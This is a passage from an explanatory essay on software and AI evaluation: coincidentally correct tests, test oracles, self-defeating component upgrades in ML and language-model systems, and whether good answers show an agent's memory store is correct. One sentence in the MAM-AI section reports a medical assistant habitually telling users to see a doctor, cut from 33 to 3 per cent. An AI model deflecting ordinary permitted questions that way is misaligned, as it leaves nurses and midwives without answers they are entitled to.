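Abou Assi and colleagues prefer the ratio of coincidentally correct tests to failing tests because they are interested in tools that help programmers find bugs. Such a tool gives a line of code a higher suspicion score if failing tests run it and passing tests don't, so each coincidentally correct test lowers the faulty line's score. But the ratio depends heavily on how many tests fail. Leaving out the Closure Compiler reduces it from 38.1 to 7.2, while the share of masked errors among tests that enter the faulty method rises only from 30 to 31 per cent.

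The two studies' rates still differ widely when calculated with the same denominator. When a fault had corrupted the state, the error vanished in 12.4 per cent of the compiler runs but in 97.4 per cent of the developers' tests. One likely reason is that the studies defined success differently. Jahangirova and colleagues compared the compiler's entire output with the correct output, so they detected any difference. Abou Assi and colleagues relied on the developers' tests, which may check only part of a result. They acknowledge that their count includes tests where the final result was wrong but the test didn't check the part that was wrong.

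The developers' tests are also an unusual sample, because a bug that stays in a program until somebody reports it has usually got past most of the tests that existed then. It isn't surprising that nearly all of them pass.

The absence of masking inside single methods is easier to explain. Abou Assi and colleagues tracked 464 tests with masked errors in nine faulty versions of two other programs, and in every case the error vanished only after the faulty function had finished. Jahangirova and colleagues' method-level runs ended before errors could vanish this way.

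Jahangirova and colleagues put the results of earlier studies at between 7.4 and 78 per cent, although their table also contains a figure of 4.89 per cent. Some of these studies counted every test that executed a fault and passed (weak coincidental correctness), while others counted only those with a corrupted state (strong coincidental correctness). In an earlier study by members of Abou Assi's group, 56.4 per cent of 19,873 tests were coincidentally correct in the weak sense and 15.7 per cent in the strong sense. The rate also varies widely between faults. Of the 148 faulty programs in that study, 41 had no masked errors, but in one program 99.3 per cent of the tests masked an error.

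Another way to measure masking is to count faults instead of tests. *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates automatically generated tests, counts a faulty program once however many tests expose it, and warns that adding up the detection rates of individual tests counts the same detection repeatedly. By this measure, masking hid none of the 22 compiler bugs that the JavaScript files triggered, because each changed the output in at least one run. The files never triggered the other 110, so bugs in that experiment went unnoticed mainly because the faulty code didn't run.

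Masking can still hide a fault from a whole set of tests. Clark and Hierons cite experiments on 11 programs, using sets of tests in which every seeded fault corrupted the program's state at least once. The output revealed at least 85 per cent of these faults, but not all.

An evaluator who knows only that a test passed needs the broadest of these counts, which includes faults that never ran. Abou Assi and colleagues ran roughly 1.53 million tests, all on programs with a known bug, and 930 failed. The compensation rate for a single test was therefore about 99.94 per cent, so one pass was almost no evidence that the program was correct.

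### Why testing the whole may not test the parts

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker proposed axioms for deciding when a set of tests is adequate. One of them, the antidecomposition axiom, holds that tests can be adequate for a program without being adequate for a component inside it. This can happen when the program uses the component in only a few of the possible ways.

Lecture notes from the University of Maryland illustrate this with a program that reads two values, sorts them with a general sorting routine and prints them. Tests that are adequate for the program only give the routine two values. Suppose the routine goes through a list once and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. It will sort any two numbers correctly but turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3.

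The routine's own output is correct in every test of the two-value program, so this isn't masking. The routine's mistake would appear only if another program gave it a longer list. The tests of the cart's world model failed to reveal its missing wall in much the same way.

Weyuker's anticomposition axiom covers the opposite case, where tests that are adequate for each of two components are inadequate for the program that combines them. The combined program therefore still needs testing even after every part has been tested separately.

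### Telling an unused fault from a hidden one

A test report doesn't show whether a fault had no effect or had an effect that vanished. Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, distinguished these cases by replaying tests on a correct program and a faulty one. The program keeps a chat window up to date from messages that may arrive late, twice or in the wrong order. They used a fixed set of 12 checks and asked someone who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten faults. The checks caught five of the ten faults.

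For the other five faults, Xu and Tao compared the complete internal state of the two programs after each step. Three faults never changed the state. One of these ignored capitalisation when comparing the names of chat sessions, but no test used two names that differed only in capitalisation. The other two faults corrupted the state. In one, the program kept a record of only the last message it had processed, so it could no longer detect duplicates of older ones. No test sent an old message again after a newer one, so the chat window always looked right.

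No check could have caught the first three faults with the existing inputs, because the program's state was correct throughout. New inputs or checks on the internal state could have caught the other two. Xu and Tao chose new inputs. They listed the kinds of input their tests lacked, predicted which fault each would expose, and added five tests that reused existing checks. Every prediction was right. But they had already studied those five faults when they designed the tests, so this doesn't show how well the improved set would do on new faults.

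Their original tests also did not detect the change when they removed the program's protection against duplicate messages, because another safeguard, which rejected messages with old sequence numbers, blocked the duplicates. This is compensation rather than masking, since a second component performed the missing one's function.

Tests can miss a fault because it never corrupts the program's state or because they don't detect the corruption, and the balance between the two varies. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) examined 312 cases in 15 projects where the tests still passed after a tool had replaced the whole body of a method with trivial code. In 63 per cent of them, the change corrupted the state during the existing tests, but the corruption didn't reach a check or the check was too weak to detect it.

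Well-chosen inputs can also make errors more likely to reach the output. Clark and Hierons describe experiments on nine changed versions of two programs. In all but one version, fewer than 23 per cent of the test sets revealed the change when testers chose inputs only to run the changed code. When testers chose inputs likely to carry the change's effect through the next few steps, the results improved considerably for both programs, and for every version of one program, more than 90 per cent of the test sets revealed the change.

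### Where to put checks inside a program

Checks on the internal state can catch an error before later code erases it, but someone has to write each check and decide what the correct state would be. Voas and Keith Miller recommended putting checks where errors are least likely to reach the output, as a compromise between having no checks and having one after every statement.

Based on their results, Jahangirova and colleagues say that a test of a single Java method only needs to check what the method returns or changes outside itself, because real errors seldom vanish before reaching that point. For tests of a whole system, they recommend also checking the results of intermediate steps. They warn against using seeded faults to decide where to put the checks, because seeded errors, unlike real ones, vanished inside methods.

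*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) introduces faults into OpenStack, a cloud computing platform, then checks the platform's responses to requests, its error logs and whether the faulty code ran. The researchers also test the resources OpenStack creates, for instance by writing data to a storage volume and reading it back. A request can return a success code even though the resource it created doesn't work. If the logs are also clean, only testing the resource would reveal the problem.

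In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) disputes the idea that tests miss faults because they check results too far from the code being tested. (An oracle is whatever decides if a result is correct.) Canedo studied an air traffic simulator in which waiting aircraft fly around an oval. A test compared the width of the oval with twice the aircraft's turning radius and allowed an error of 6 per cent. A fault that changed the speed from 230 to 200 knots made the oval 24 per cent too narrow, but the test passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed.

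No input could have exposed this fault, because the measured width and the expected width always changed together. When Canedo calculated the expected values from published aviation rules, the tests caught 21 of 46 seeded faults, up from 12. Canedo also changed a good test elsewhere in the simulator to take its expected value from the code under test, and detections fell from 18 of 19 to 14.

To test the role of distance, Canedo used a check that a terrain warning appears exactly when an aircraft is descending. The check read the aircraft's vertical speed from the simulator. Giving it an independent expected value did not change its detection of 57 faults in the warning code. When the set also included faults in the code that calculates vertical speed, the check caught three more faults with the independent value than without it, all in the speed code. Both versions of the check were equally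 far from the code, so distance can't explain the improvement.

This shows that distance isn't the whole explanation, but it may still matter. Canedo never measured distance and worked on a single simulator, whereas Langdon varied the depth of an error directly and found a large effect. Canedo also notes that some faults survive for a reason neither explanation covers, because a second safeguard does the same job as the broken one.

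Both findings affect where to place checks. A check close to the fault can detect an error before it vanishes, but it still needs an expected value from a source that the fault can't affect. Grading Barbara's assistant by comparing its answers with its own memory store would repeat the mistake in the aircraft test, because a false job title in the store would count as correct.

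## Can a better component make a machine-learning system worse?

Programmers divide software into modules so that they can improve one without disturbing the others. This works because each module has a specification of what the others can rely on. Machine-learning models usually have no such specification. A model that uses another's output learns from that output, errors included, so changing the first model can make the second perform worse, a problem engineers call entanglement.

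In *Fixes That Fail* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues studied how entanglement affects upgrades, before systems built from several language models were common. Other researchers had already described entanglement, and some had reported changes that improved a model on its own test but made it less useful for other tasks. Wu and colleagues defined a self-defeating improvement as an update that lowers a model's error on its own test but raises the error of at least one downstream model, even after developers retrain that model on the new output. The retraining condition excludes cases where the downstream model does worse only because it was not trained on the new output.

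Developers could sometimes avoid the problem by training all the models together, but this is often impractical. A cloud company may own one of the models, another may need retraining every few hours, and some, such as decision trees, don't work with the usual method of joint training. A single upstream model may have thousands of consumers with different requirements.

### Where the extra error comes from

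Let *v* be the upstream model and *w* the downstream model that uses its output. Let *R*(*w*, *v*) be the average error of *w* with that output, and *R*\* the lowest error that any system could achieve. Between these are two other quantities. *R*_any(*v*) is the lowest error that any consumer of *v*'s output could achieve, and *R*_kind(*v*) is the lowest error for consumers of the kind the developers have chosen, such as those that can only separate classes with a straight line. Wu and colleagues split the avoidable error into three parts, which in this notation are

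*R*(*w*, *v*) − *R*\* = [*R*_any(*v*) − *R*\*] + [*R*_kind(*v*) − *R*_any(*v*)] + [*R*(*w*, *v*) − *R*_kind(*v*)]

The brackets contain, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. Suppose 5 per cent error is unavoidable and the three parts add 4, 3 and 3 points, for a total error of 15 per cent. An update might cut the upstream error to 2 points but raise the other two to 7 and 4. The total would then rise to 18 per cent, even though an ideal downstream model would make fewer errors with the new upstream output.

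The upstream error can rise when *v* improves on its own test, because the test may not measure what *w* needs. For example, a model trained to tell cats from dogs may get better at it by representing all dogs in nearly the same way. A downstream model that identifies breeds then has less information to use.

The approximation error rises when the consumer is too simple to use the improvement. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, the upstream model places each example at a point on a plane, and the consumer separates two classes with a straight line. The improved model puts the points closer to their true positions, but separating the classes then requires a curve. The estimation error rises when the consumer can represent the right curve but has too little data to learn it, as in another illustration with only six training examples.

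### When two errors cancel

A model that uses the outputs of two others can depend on their errors offsetting each other. Suppose one model counts the people in room A, another counts the people in room B, and a third adds the counts. Room A has six people and room B has five, two of whom are standing by the door between the rooms. The first model wrongly counts those two as being in A and reports eight, while the second misses them and reports three. The total, 11, is correct, and it stays correct however many people in B stand by the door.

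If developers correct the first model, it reports six and the total falls to nine. Retraining the third model can't fully solve this, because the number of people by the door varies and neither count now reveals it. Before the correction, perfect totals would have suggested that both counting models were accurate. The drop in accuracy afterward seems to be the corrected model's fault, even though it is the only one of the two that counts correctly.

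Wu and colleagues call the extra error in such cases upstream compatibility error. It arises because the best version of one upstream model depends on what the other one does. They also describe updating a weaker model to give exactly the same output as a better one. This improves the weaker model, but the downstream model loses any extra information the old version had provided. They suggest that something similar could happen in advertising, where one model predicts clicks and another predicts purchases. The two models' predictions are likely to be related because a purchase can only follow a click.

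### An upgrade to a driving system

Wu and colleagues looked for self-defeating improvements in a system that detects cars and pedestrians with two cameras. A depth model compares the two images and estimates each point's disparity, or how far the point shifts from one image to the other. The point's depth is *z* = *C*/*d*, where *d* is the disparity and *C* is a constant for the cameras. A simple program turns the depths into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and the detectors search the cloud for objects.

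They trained the original depth model to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The new model had a lower average disparity error (1.21 against 1.28). They then trained detectors on each model's output and scored them by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100. With the Point-RCNN detector, the score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for cars and from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians. With another detector, Frustum PointNet, the car score also fell by about a point, but the pedestrian score barely changed (43.02 to 43.10).

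The formula for depth helps to explain the result for cars. At depth *z*, a small disparity error δ causes a depth error of about *z*²δ/*C*, so the same disparity error causes 16 times as much depth error at 40 metres as at 10. Training on depth therefore gives distant points more weight. The new model's disparity error was lower than the original's within 20 metres (about 1.2 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (about 1.2 against 1.1), and most cars were far away.

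It is reasonable to blame the depth model for the lower car score, since it had become less accurate at the distances that mattered most. The disparity test is also at fault, because it showed the change as an improvement. If Wu and colleagues had compared errors in metres, the original model might have scored better.

For pedestrians, blaming the depth model would be a mistake. The test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. However, the detector had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and Wu and colleagues suspected that noisier data on the distant ones made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. They retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, and the new depth model now did better. These are the scores for Point-RCNN:

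| Source of depth | Detector trained on all pedestrians | Detector trained on nearby pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.42 | 30.53 |
| New model | 27.64 | 34.20 |
| True depth | 55.19 | 55.19 |

Which depth model looked better therefore depended on the detector's training data. A developer using Point-RCNN still had no reason to switch, because the original model with the original detector scored highest by a small margin. With Frustum PointNet, the new depth model and the restricted training gave the best result, 46.14.

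Replacing the estimated depth with true depth, an example of oracle substitution, shows how much better depth could improve the scores. With true depth, Point-RCNN's car score rose to 68.06, about 28 points above its score with the original depth model, whereas the update had lowered it by only about one point. For pedestrians, true depth raised the score by about 21 points, and the update lowered it by nearly seven. Depth was clearly important to both detectors, but a small gain in its average accuracy did not bring them closer to their scores with true depth. Those scores were also well below 100, so much of the remaining error came from elsewhere in the system.

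### When better input hardly matters

In other systems, a large improvement upstream has almost no effect on downstream performance. Imputation means filling in missing values in a table, such as a patient's unrecorded blood pressure, usually before training a model to predict something from the table. The simplest method fills every gap with the column's average. More elaborate methods estimate each missing value from the rest of the row.

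Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, removed 20 or 50 per cent of the values at random from 19 datasets. They filled the gaps with four methods and trained three kinds of predictor on the completed tables. Because they knew the removed values, they could score the imputations directly as well as scoring the predictions. They used *R*² for both, which is 1 when estimates are perfect and 0 when they are no better than guessing the average.

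Better imputation usually went with better prediction, but the gain in prediction was typically at most a tenth of the gain in imputation. For XGBoost, a powerful method that combines many decision trees, it was at most about a fortieth. With half the values missing, the best imputation method beat the column average by about 0.3, which would raise the *R*² of XGBoost's predictions by about 0.0075.

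XGBoost can compensate because a flexible model can learn to treat the column average as a sign that the value is missing and rely on the other columns instead. Le Morvan and Varoquaux cite an earlier proof that, with enough data, a sufficiently flexible model can make the best possible predictions after almost any fixed method of imputation. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the upstream and approximation errors are then zero, and the estimation error shrinks as the data grows.

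Adding columns that mark which values were missing weakened the link further. In a dataset on bicycle hire, a simple neural network gained 0.23 points of prediction *R*² for each point of imputation *R*². With the extra columns, better imputation no longer improved its predictions. The markers helped even though the values were missing at random, which meant the markers carried no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux think the markers make it easier for a model to treat real and filled-in values differently.

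In another experiment, the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, as when people with high incomes are less willing to report them. Without the markers, more accurate imputation made the predictions of XGBoost and of a neural network called SAINT slightly worse on average. This is probably because a model can recognise the column average as a filled-in value, but a realistic estimate hides that the value was missing.

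Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the filled-in values are right. Errors in those values are harmless if only the predictor uses them, but a doctor who reads an imputed blood pressure as a measurement needs it to be accurate. Le Morvan and Varoquaux also cite Shadbahr and colleagues (2023), who found that poorly reconstructed data had little effect on classification but might make interpretations of the model more misleading.

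### How far upstream errors spread

A direct way to measure the effect of upstream errors is to compare the final error rate after correct and incorrect intermediate output. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke et al., 2026) makes this comparison for a series of language models that prepare data for testing AI reviewers of scientific papers. The models split human reviews into separate opinions and assign each to categories such as experimental design or clarity of writing. When a paper's authors disputed an opinion, a later step decides whether the reviewer was wrong.

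Human annotators checked the results for 50 papers, and Deng and colleagues weighted the errors by the number of words in each review. The later step was wrong 31.41 per cent of the time when the categories were right and 47.45 per cent when they were wrong, so its compensation rate was about 53 per cent, against a success rate of 69 per cent with correct categories. By the odds rule, a correct final decision multiplies the odds that the categories were right by only 1.3. The step probably got some decisions right by luck after a wrong category, because it mostly chooses between keeping an opinion and rejecting it.

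The 16-point difference is large, but only 11 per cent of the text had wrong categories, and those cases contained 15.73 per cent of the later step's errors. If their error rate had matched that of the rest, the overall rate would have fallen only from about 33.2 to 31.4 per cent. Even that may overstate the benefit, since Deng and colleagues think part of the remaining error comes from papers that are hard to judge. The later step itself is the better target for improvement.

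Errors may build up more in longer tasks. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data-analysis tasks that averaged 33 requests, with later requests often depending on much earlier results. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. The paper attributed 52 to 69 per cent of failures to long-horizon errors, which include mistakes carried over from earlier requests. Agents also did worse when a request drew on more of the earlier results, so carried-over mistakes do not explain the whole decline.

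### Upgrades in systems of language models

Several recent studies have replaced one part of a system built from language models and measured the change in the final result. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) tested a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The assistant runs entirely on a phone, where it searches clinical guidelines and gives the three most relevant passages to a small language model. On questions from Kenyan clinics, a better search model raised the share of useful passages from 0.270 to 0.396. But the share of key facts that appeared in the answers hardly changed, from 0.125 to 0.126, and it was higher (0.178) when the language model received no passages.

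Ren considered whether the assistant's habit of telling users to see a doctor was hiding the benefit. New instructions cut such replies from 33 to 3 per cent and improved the answers, but the assistant still did best without passages. Ren concluded that the small model was not using the passages well. The better search model found more relevant text, but it would have looked worthless if judged by the answers alone.

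Whether upgrading a component helps depends on what currently limits the system. *Omni-Decision* (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about video, sound and other media, with one model to perceive the material and another to plan. Replacing the planner with a weaker model lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, while using the same weaker model for perception lowered it by 15.8. With an even weaker planner, the quality of perception made almost no difference. Accuracy was 14.72 per cent, and weakening perception as well lowered it only to 13.89.

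*Distilling Neuro-Symbolic Programs into 3D Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a system that locates objects in 3D scenes. Plans from Claude 4.5 Opus, a much more powerful model, added only 0.2 to 0.3 points, while a stronger perception model brought the system close to its score with perfect perception. Neither result shows much about how good a planner or perception model is in general, since the same planner might add 20 points to a different system.

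Upgrades sometimes make a system worse. In *SAT* (2026), which trains several language models to work as a team, replacing one member with Llama 3.1-8B lowered the combined score by 0.6 points, although it increased the team's total size. Gemma-3-12B in the same position raised the score by 3.2, and smaller replacements reduced it by 1.0 to 4.6, so larger models generally helped. *MonoScale* (2026) explains how adding a strong agent can make a system worse if the router, the component that assigns tasks, sends that agent work it isn't suited to.

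Choosing the best model for each part separately may not produce the best system either. *PLanAR* (2026) gave each module of a robot the model that scored best on that module's job, but the combination did not consistently beat one strong model used throughout. Similarly, *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that stronger models did not consistently give more correct results.

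There is also evidence that improving a component usually improves the system. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) describes a method that chooses a model for each component on the assumption that better components often make a better system. The method outperformed using the same model for every component by 5 to 70 per cent. This is compatible with the other results, because the assumption can be true often enough to guide a search and still fail for a particular upgrade. Developers therefore need to rerun the whole system after an upgrade, even when the new component scores better on its own.

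When an attempted repair lowers the end score, the repair may have failed to improve the component, so the drop doesn't prove that a better component made the system worse. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a customer-service agent with four modules, which rewrite the request, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. They replaced each module's output in turn with that of a stronger model, and results improved most when they replaced the output of the router, which chooses the tool. But adding examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions made results worse for two of the three language models they tested.

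Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. A simpler explanation is that the examples made the router worse at choosing tools. Its share of correct choices fell from 37.8 to 33.3 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, and from 44.9 to 24.5 per cent with Qwen3-32b. Substituting correct outputs for the router's had helped a great deal, but using a stronger model for the router had almost no effect. Depth in the driving system could also have been improved a great deal, but the upgrade did not achieve this.

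### Losses between components

A component can also do its job correctly but leave out information the next one needs. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had language models solve mathematics problems in four stages. They compared versions in which every stage received the original problem with versions in which later stages received only what earlier ones passed on. Withholding the problem lowered accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points. On one of the two sets of problems, replacing it with irrelevant text did not help, which suggests that the loss came from the missing information rather than the shorter input.

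One stage listed the quantities in a problem. Such a list can include every quantity and still omit that one is twice another. When Bu and colleagues had this stage list the relationships as well, the loss shrank for all nine models they tested on one set of problems. In the version where a later stage also receives the original problem, that stage can recover the relationships from it, so a good final score is weak evidence that the list was good.

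A more capable agent can be worse at identifying which repairs will help another agent. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) examined repairs for an agent that had failed at simulated household tasks. A repair replaces one of the agent's actions, and the researchers tested each candidate by letting an agent continue from that point several times. Versions of the agent that had received further training succeeded in 21 to 46 per cent of attempts from the same starting positions, against 12 per cent for the original. But using them to choose repairs for the original agent lost 77 to 84 per cent of the benefit of choosing carefully. A repair that works for a trained version may leave the original in a position from which it still can't finish the task.

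## Do correct answers show that a knowledge base is correct?

A knowledge base is a store of facts that a program consults. People write some knowledge bases, such as a company's pricing rules, but an assistant with long-term memory writes most of its own. Users usually see only the program's answers.

### How facts enter and leave the store

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes an agent's memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading records. What the agent reads affects what it does, which affects what it writes, so one bad entry can mislead it for many steps.

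Toma and colleagues tested a system with the same four stages as the assistant that stored Barbara's job title. The system extracts observations, each a single claim, from a document. For each observation, it searches for the most similar stored fact, and a language model decides whether to create a new fact, add details to the stored one, replace it, reinforce it (raising its confidence score without changing its text) or do nothing.

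Every stage can introduce errors. The model may overlook a claim, or the search may miss an existing fact, leaving two versions of it in the store. To stop old documents from overwriting newer facts, the system treats their updates as reinforcement, which leaves the fact's text unchanged. This safeguard can also keep out useful details. In one test, a document reports that a customer has chosen a cloud service, and then an older document arrives that explains the drawbacks of two alternatives. The system can't add those reasons to the fact.

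Some errors stay hidden for a long time. Du describes agents that repeatedly summarise their own history to save space. An instruction such as "never call the production database directly" may survive the first summary but disappear by the third, and nobody will notice until the agent needs it.

### Thirty facts that change over time

Toma and colleagues built a benchmark called FEB-30 to compare the contents of a store with the answers it supports. Each of its 30 fact histories covers two to seven documents and lists the claims that the store should contain after every document. In one history, a customer runs a three-terabyte database on its own premises, evaluates two cloud databases, chooses one and starts to migrate. Later documents contain only new information, so the system has to retain the earlier information.

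Language models wrote 127 emails, meeting notes and similar documents from these lists, along with 20 irrelevant documents as a distraction. Three other models had to agree that each document supported its claims and added no other facts.

For the direct score, a judge model checked after each document whether the stored facts contained each expected claim. The score is the average share of claims covered over all the stages of a history. For the end-task score, a model answered a question about the final stage, and the judge gave the answer 1 if it was right, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong. Toma and colleagues ran the whole test 11 times, with these average results:

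| What the histories were built to test | Direct score (%) | Answer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation by the language model | 82.2 | 54.5 |
| Facts that are hard to retrieve | 60.3 | 50.9 |
| Choosing the right operation | 70.8 | 48.9 |
| Merging several observations | 52.8 | 49.2 |
| Change over time | 59.3 | 47.3 |
| Several authors | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| All 30 histories | 60.6 | 48.8 |

The two scores for a history differed by 0.168 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 21 per cent of cases, one score was above 0.5 and the other below. Cohen's kappa for agreement on passing or failing was only 0.118, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Toma and colleagues conclude that someone relying on the answers alone would misjudge the system about one time in five.

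### False fails outnumbered false passes

The direct score was more than five points higher than the answer score in 18 of the 30 histories, and the two were within five points of each other in nine. The answer score was more than five points higher in only three, and the answers in those three were at most partly right. Most of the disagreement was therefore in the opposite direction from the false passes that Toma and colleagues emphasize in their argument.

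The clearest example is the set of histories built to show compensation, which were supposed to produce a faulty store but good answers. Instead, the store's direct score was 28 points higher than the answer score. This is presented in an appendix as the intended result ("memory is correct but QA underestimates"), which contradicts the paper's description of the category.

The answering model was unlikely to compensate for flaws in the knowledge base, for two reasons. It was told to use only the retrieved facts, and to say so if they were not enough. Toma and colleagues had also invented the facts, so the model could not have learned them in training. It could still piece together an answer from fragments.

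The answer score also distinguished poorly between stores. The averages and standard deviations published for each history imply that 280 of the 330 answers were partly right, 21 were fully right and 29 were wrong. Ten of the fully right answers came from a history where the direct score was 100 per cent in every run, so at most 11 answers, or 3 per cent, were fully right despite a flawed store. In 16 histories, the answer was partly right in all 11 runs. Because most stores got the same answer score, it couldn't agree closely with any other measure, which probably explains part of the low kappa.

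The direct score can also miss errors, because it counts the expected claims that are present but deducts nothing for extra ones. If Barbara's store contained both her old title and her new one, it could still get full marks. One of the compensation histories was built to produce duplicate facts, and its direct score was 100 per cent in every run. Some stores may therefore have contained errors that didn't lower the direct score, and false passes may have been more common than reported.

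Toma and colleagues report a direct score of 60.6 per cent and also that 71.4 per cent of the expected claims were missing from the store. These figures seem hard to reconcile, but partial credit can explain most of the difference. The judge could give half a mark when a stored fact was related to a claim but incomplete. If 29 per cent of claims were fully present, 64 per cent partly present and 7 per cent absent, the score would be about 61 per cent, and a strict standard that counted partly present claims as missing would put 71 per cent in that category. This explanation fits with the paper's finding that the system stored at least something on the topic 98.8 per cent of the time.

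However, partial credit can't explain the results for two histories, which had a direct score of 100 per cent in every run but miss rates of 11 and 17 per cent. The paper defines the miss rate as the complement of claim coverage, so the direct scores and miss rates can't both be right unless the researchers calculated them differently. The answers understated the store's quality, but the store was still mostly incomplete on the strict standard.

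Timing might also explain some of the gap, because the direct score covers every stage of a history while the question is only about the last one. Average coverage falls from 65 per cent after the first document to 50 per cent after the fifth. Toma and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, but the longest histories are also the hardest, which could lower the later averages too. Within the hardest group, coverage barely changed, from 50 per cent after the first document to 52 per cent after the seventh. Coverage fell in the middle group, from 76 to 57 per cent after five documents, so forgetting may account for a few points of the gap.

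The system chose the expected operation, such as creating or updating a fact, only 20.1 per cent of the time. Toma and colleagues rightly point out that the answers would never have revealed this. But how often the system chooses the expected operation is weak evidence about the store's contents, because it can choose the wrong operation and still store the right information. In the histories about change over time, it chose the expected operation 0.4 per cent of the time but changed the store in 91 per cent of the cases where a change was due. In a history about removing duplicates, it chose the expected operation every time but missed 98 per cent of the claims.

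FEB-30 is small, with four to six histories in each category. The 330 comparisons are repeated runs of the same 30 histories, but the paper's significance test treats them as 330 separate cases, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged both the store and the answers. The gap persisted when the researchers simplified the system, revised the documents or switched to a newer language model, averaging between 0.158 and 0.181 each time, but all of these were versions of one system.

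### Good answers from a nearly empty store

False passes are easier to find in the results of Chen and colleagues, who tested several memory systems on conversations about invented users. In the longer version of their benchmark, they added irrelevant exchanges until each user's conversations reached about a million tokens (words or parts of words). On this version, one system, Mem0, stored only 3.2 per cent of the facts it should have and made 1.45 per cent of the required updates correctly, but it still answered 28.1 per cent of the questions correctly.

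The choice of questions is part of the explanation. Of the 3,467 questions, 828 (24 per cent) ask about things the user never mentioned, and the right response is to admit not knowing. A system with an empty store can get these right. Mem0 had also kept a larger share of the important facts, scoring 11.9 per cent when Chen and colleagues weighted facts by importance.

The answers distinguished good stores from bad ones. On the shorter conversations, Mem0 stored 42.9 per cent of the facts and answered 53.0 per cent of the questions correctly. On the longer conversations, the best system, MemOS, stored 81.9 per cent and answered 64.4 per cent correctly. An evaluator could have used the answers to pick MemOS over Mem0, but not to estimate how much either had stored.

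The answers were even less informative about false entries. MemOS stored nearly 100,000 entries for the longer conversations, and they averaged only 44 per cent on the accuracy check. Chen and colleagues also had the assistant in the conversations mention false memories that the user never confirmed, and MemOS ignored only 29 per cent of them. MemOS still gave the best answers because it had stored most of the true facts and few questions depended on the false entries, but anyone reading the store as a record of the user's life would come across all of them.

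### When random facts worked as well

If a nearly empty store can support some correct answers, a store full of irrelevant facts might do so too. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, using models derived from BERT, an early language model that developers trained further for particular tasks. Other researchers had tried to improve these models by adding facts from a knowledge graph, a network that links things by their relationships. For a sentence about AT&T, for example, a program would look up the company in the graph and feed a related fact into the model.

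Those researchers had mostly judged the added facts by the final score. Fu and colleagues used placebo substitution instead, replacing the matching facts with random ones from the same graph. Across 12 datasets, the random facts did about as well. On the Open Entity task, the ERNIE model scored 75.33 with matching facts, 75.37 with random facts, and 75.07 with random numbers in place of facts. The published score for BERT without any added facts was 73.56, so comparing any of the three versions with it would have suggested that knowledge helped.

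Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the facts as noise, and that a little noise during training made them more robust. Some of the gain over plain BERT may also come from differences in training, since plain BERT's score came from an earlier paper. Either way, the improvement was not evidence that the facts were relevant, let alone correct.

The experiment doesn't show that the models would have ignored wrong facts in practice. Fu and colleagues supplied random facts during both training and testing, so a model could learn to ignore them. A model trained on matching facts might have relied on them and made mistakes when given random ones.

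As a remedy, Fu and colleagues built a smaller graph that gave only each thing's name, type and general category, and they report that the models then made proper use of matching facts. A year later, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, found a similar problem in recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Removing the knowledge graph, distorting it at random or shrinking it did not necessarily make recommendations less accurate on four common datasets, even for new users, for whom outside knowledge might seem most useful.

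### Correct answers without enough information

Today's assistants usually receive facts as text alongside the question, without any special training on them. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined how often such assistants answer correctly when the retrieved text lacks enough information. They count a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even a false one. Sufficiency is therefore a weaker standard than correctness, but checking it doesn't require knowing the true answer.

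A language model sorted the questions from three datasets by whether their text was sufficient to answer them. On a set of 115 questions that people had also labelled, its labels matched theirs 93 per cent of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4o, one of the models tested, answered correctly in each group. The last column gives the factor by which one correct answer multiplies the odds that the text was sufficient.

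| Questions | Correct with sufficient text (%) | Correct with insufficient text (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 89.1 | 44.1 | 2.0 |
| Musique | 83.4 | 61.4 | 1.4 |
| HotpotQA | 71.9 | 59.5 | 1.2 |
| The 115 questions labelled by people | 82.5 | 23.1 | 3.6 |

Joren and colleagues give several reasons why models answered correctly when the text was insufficient. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question. Sometimes the text supplied one step of the reasoning and the model knew the others, as when a passage listed the actresses in a film but not the television roles they had played. The sorting model also made mistakes. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the cases, but models also correctly answered some questions that they had got wrong without any text, so an insufficient text can still help.

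The ratio is highest on the questions labelled by people, which Joren and colleagues chose because they were difficult and depended on the text. When the text was insufficient, the other models they tested answered only 8 to 10 per cent of these questions correctly. A developer can therefore lower the compensation rate by choosing similar questions. These rates are for models from 2024, and newer models know more.

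### Search agents that already know the answer

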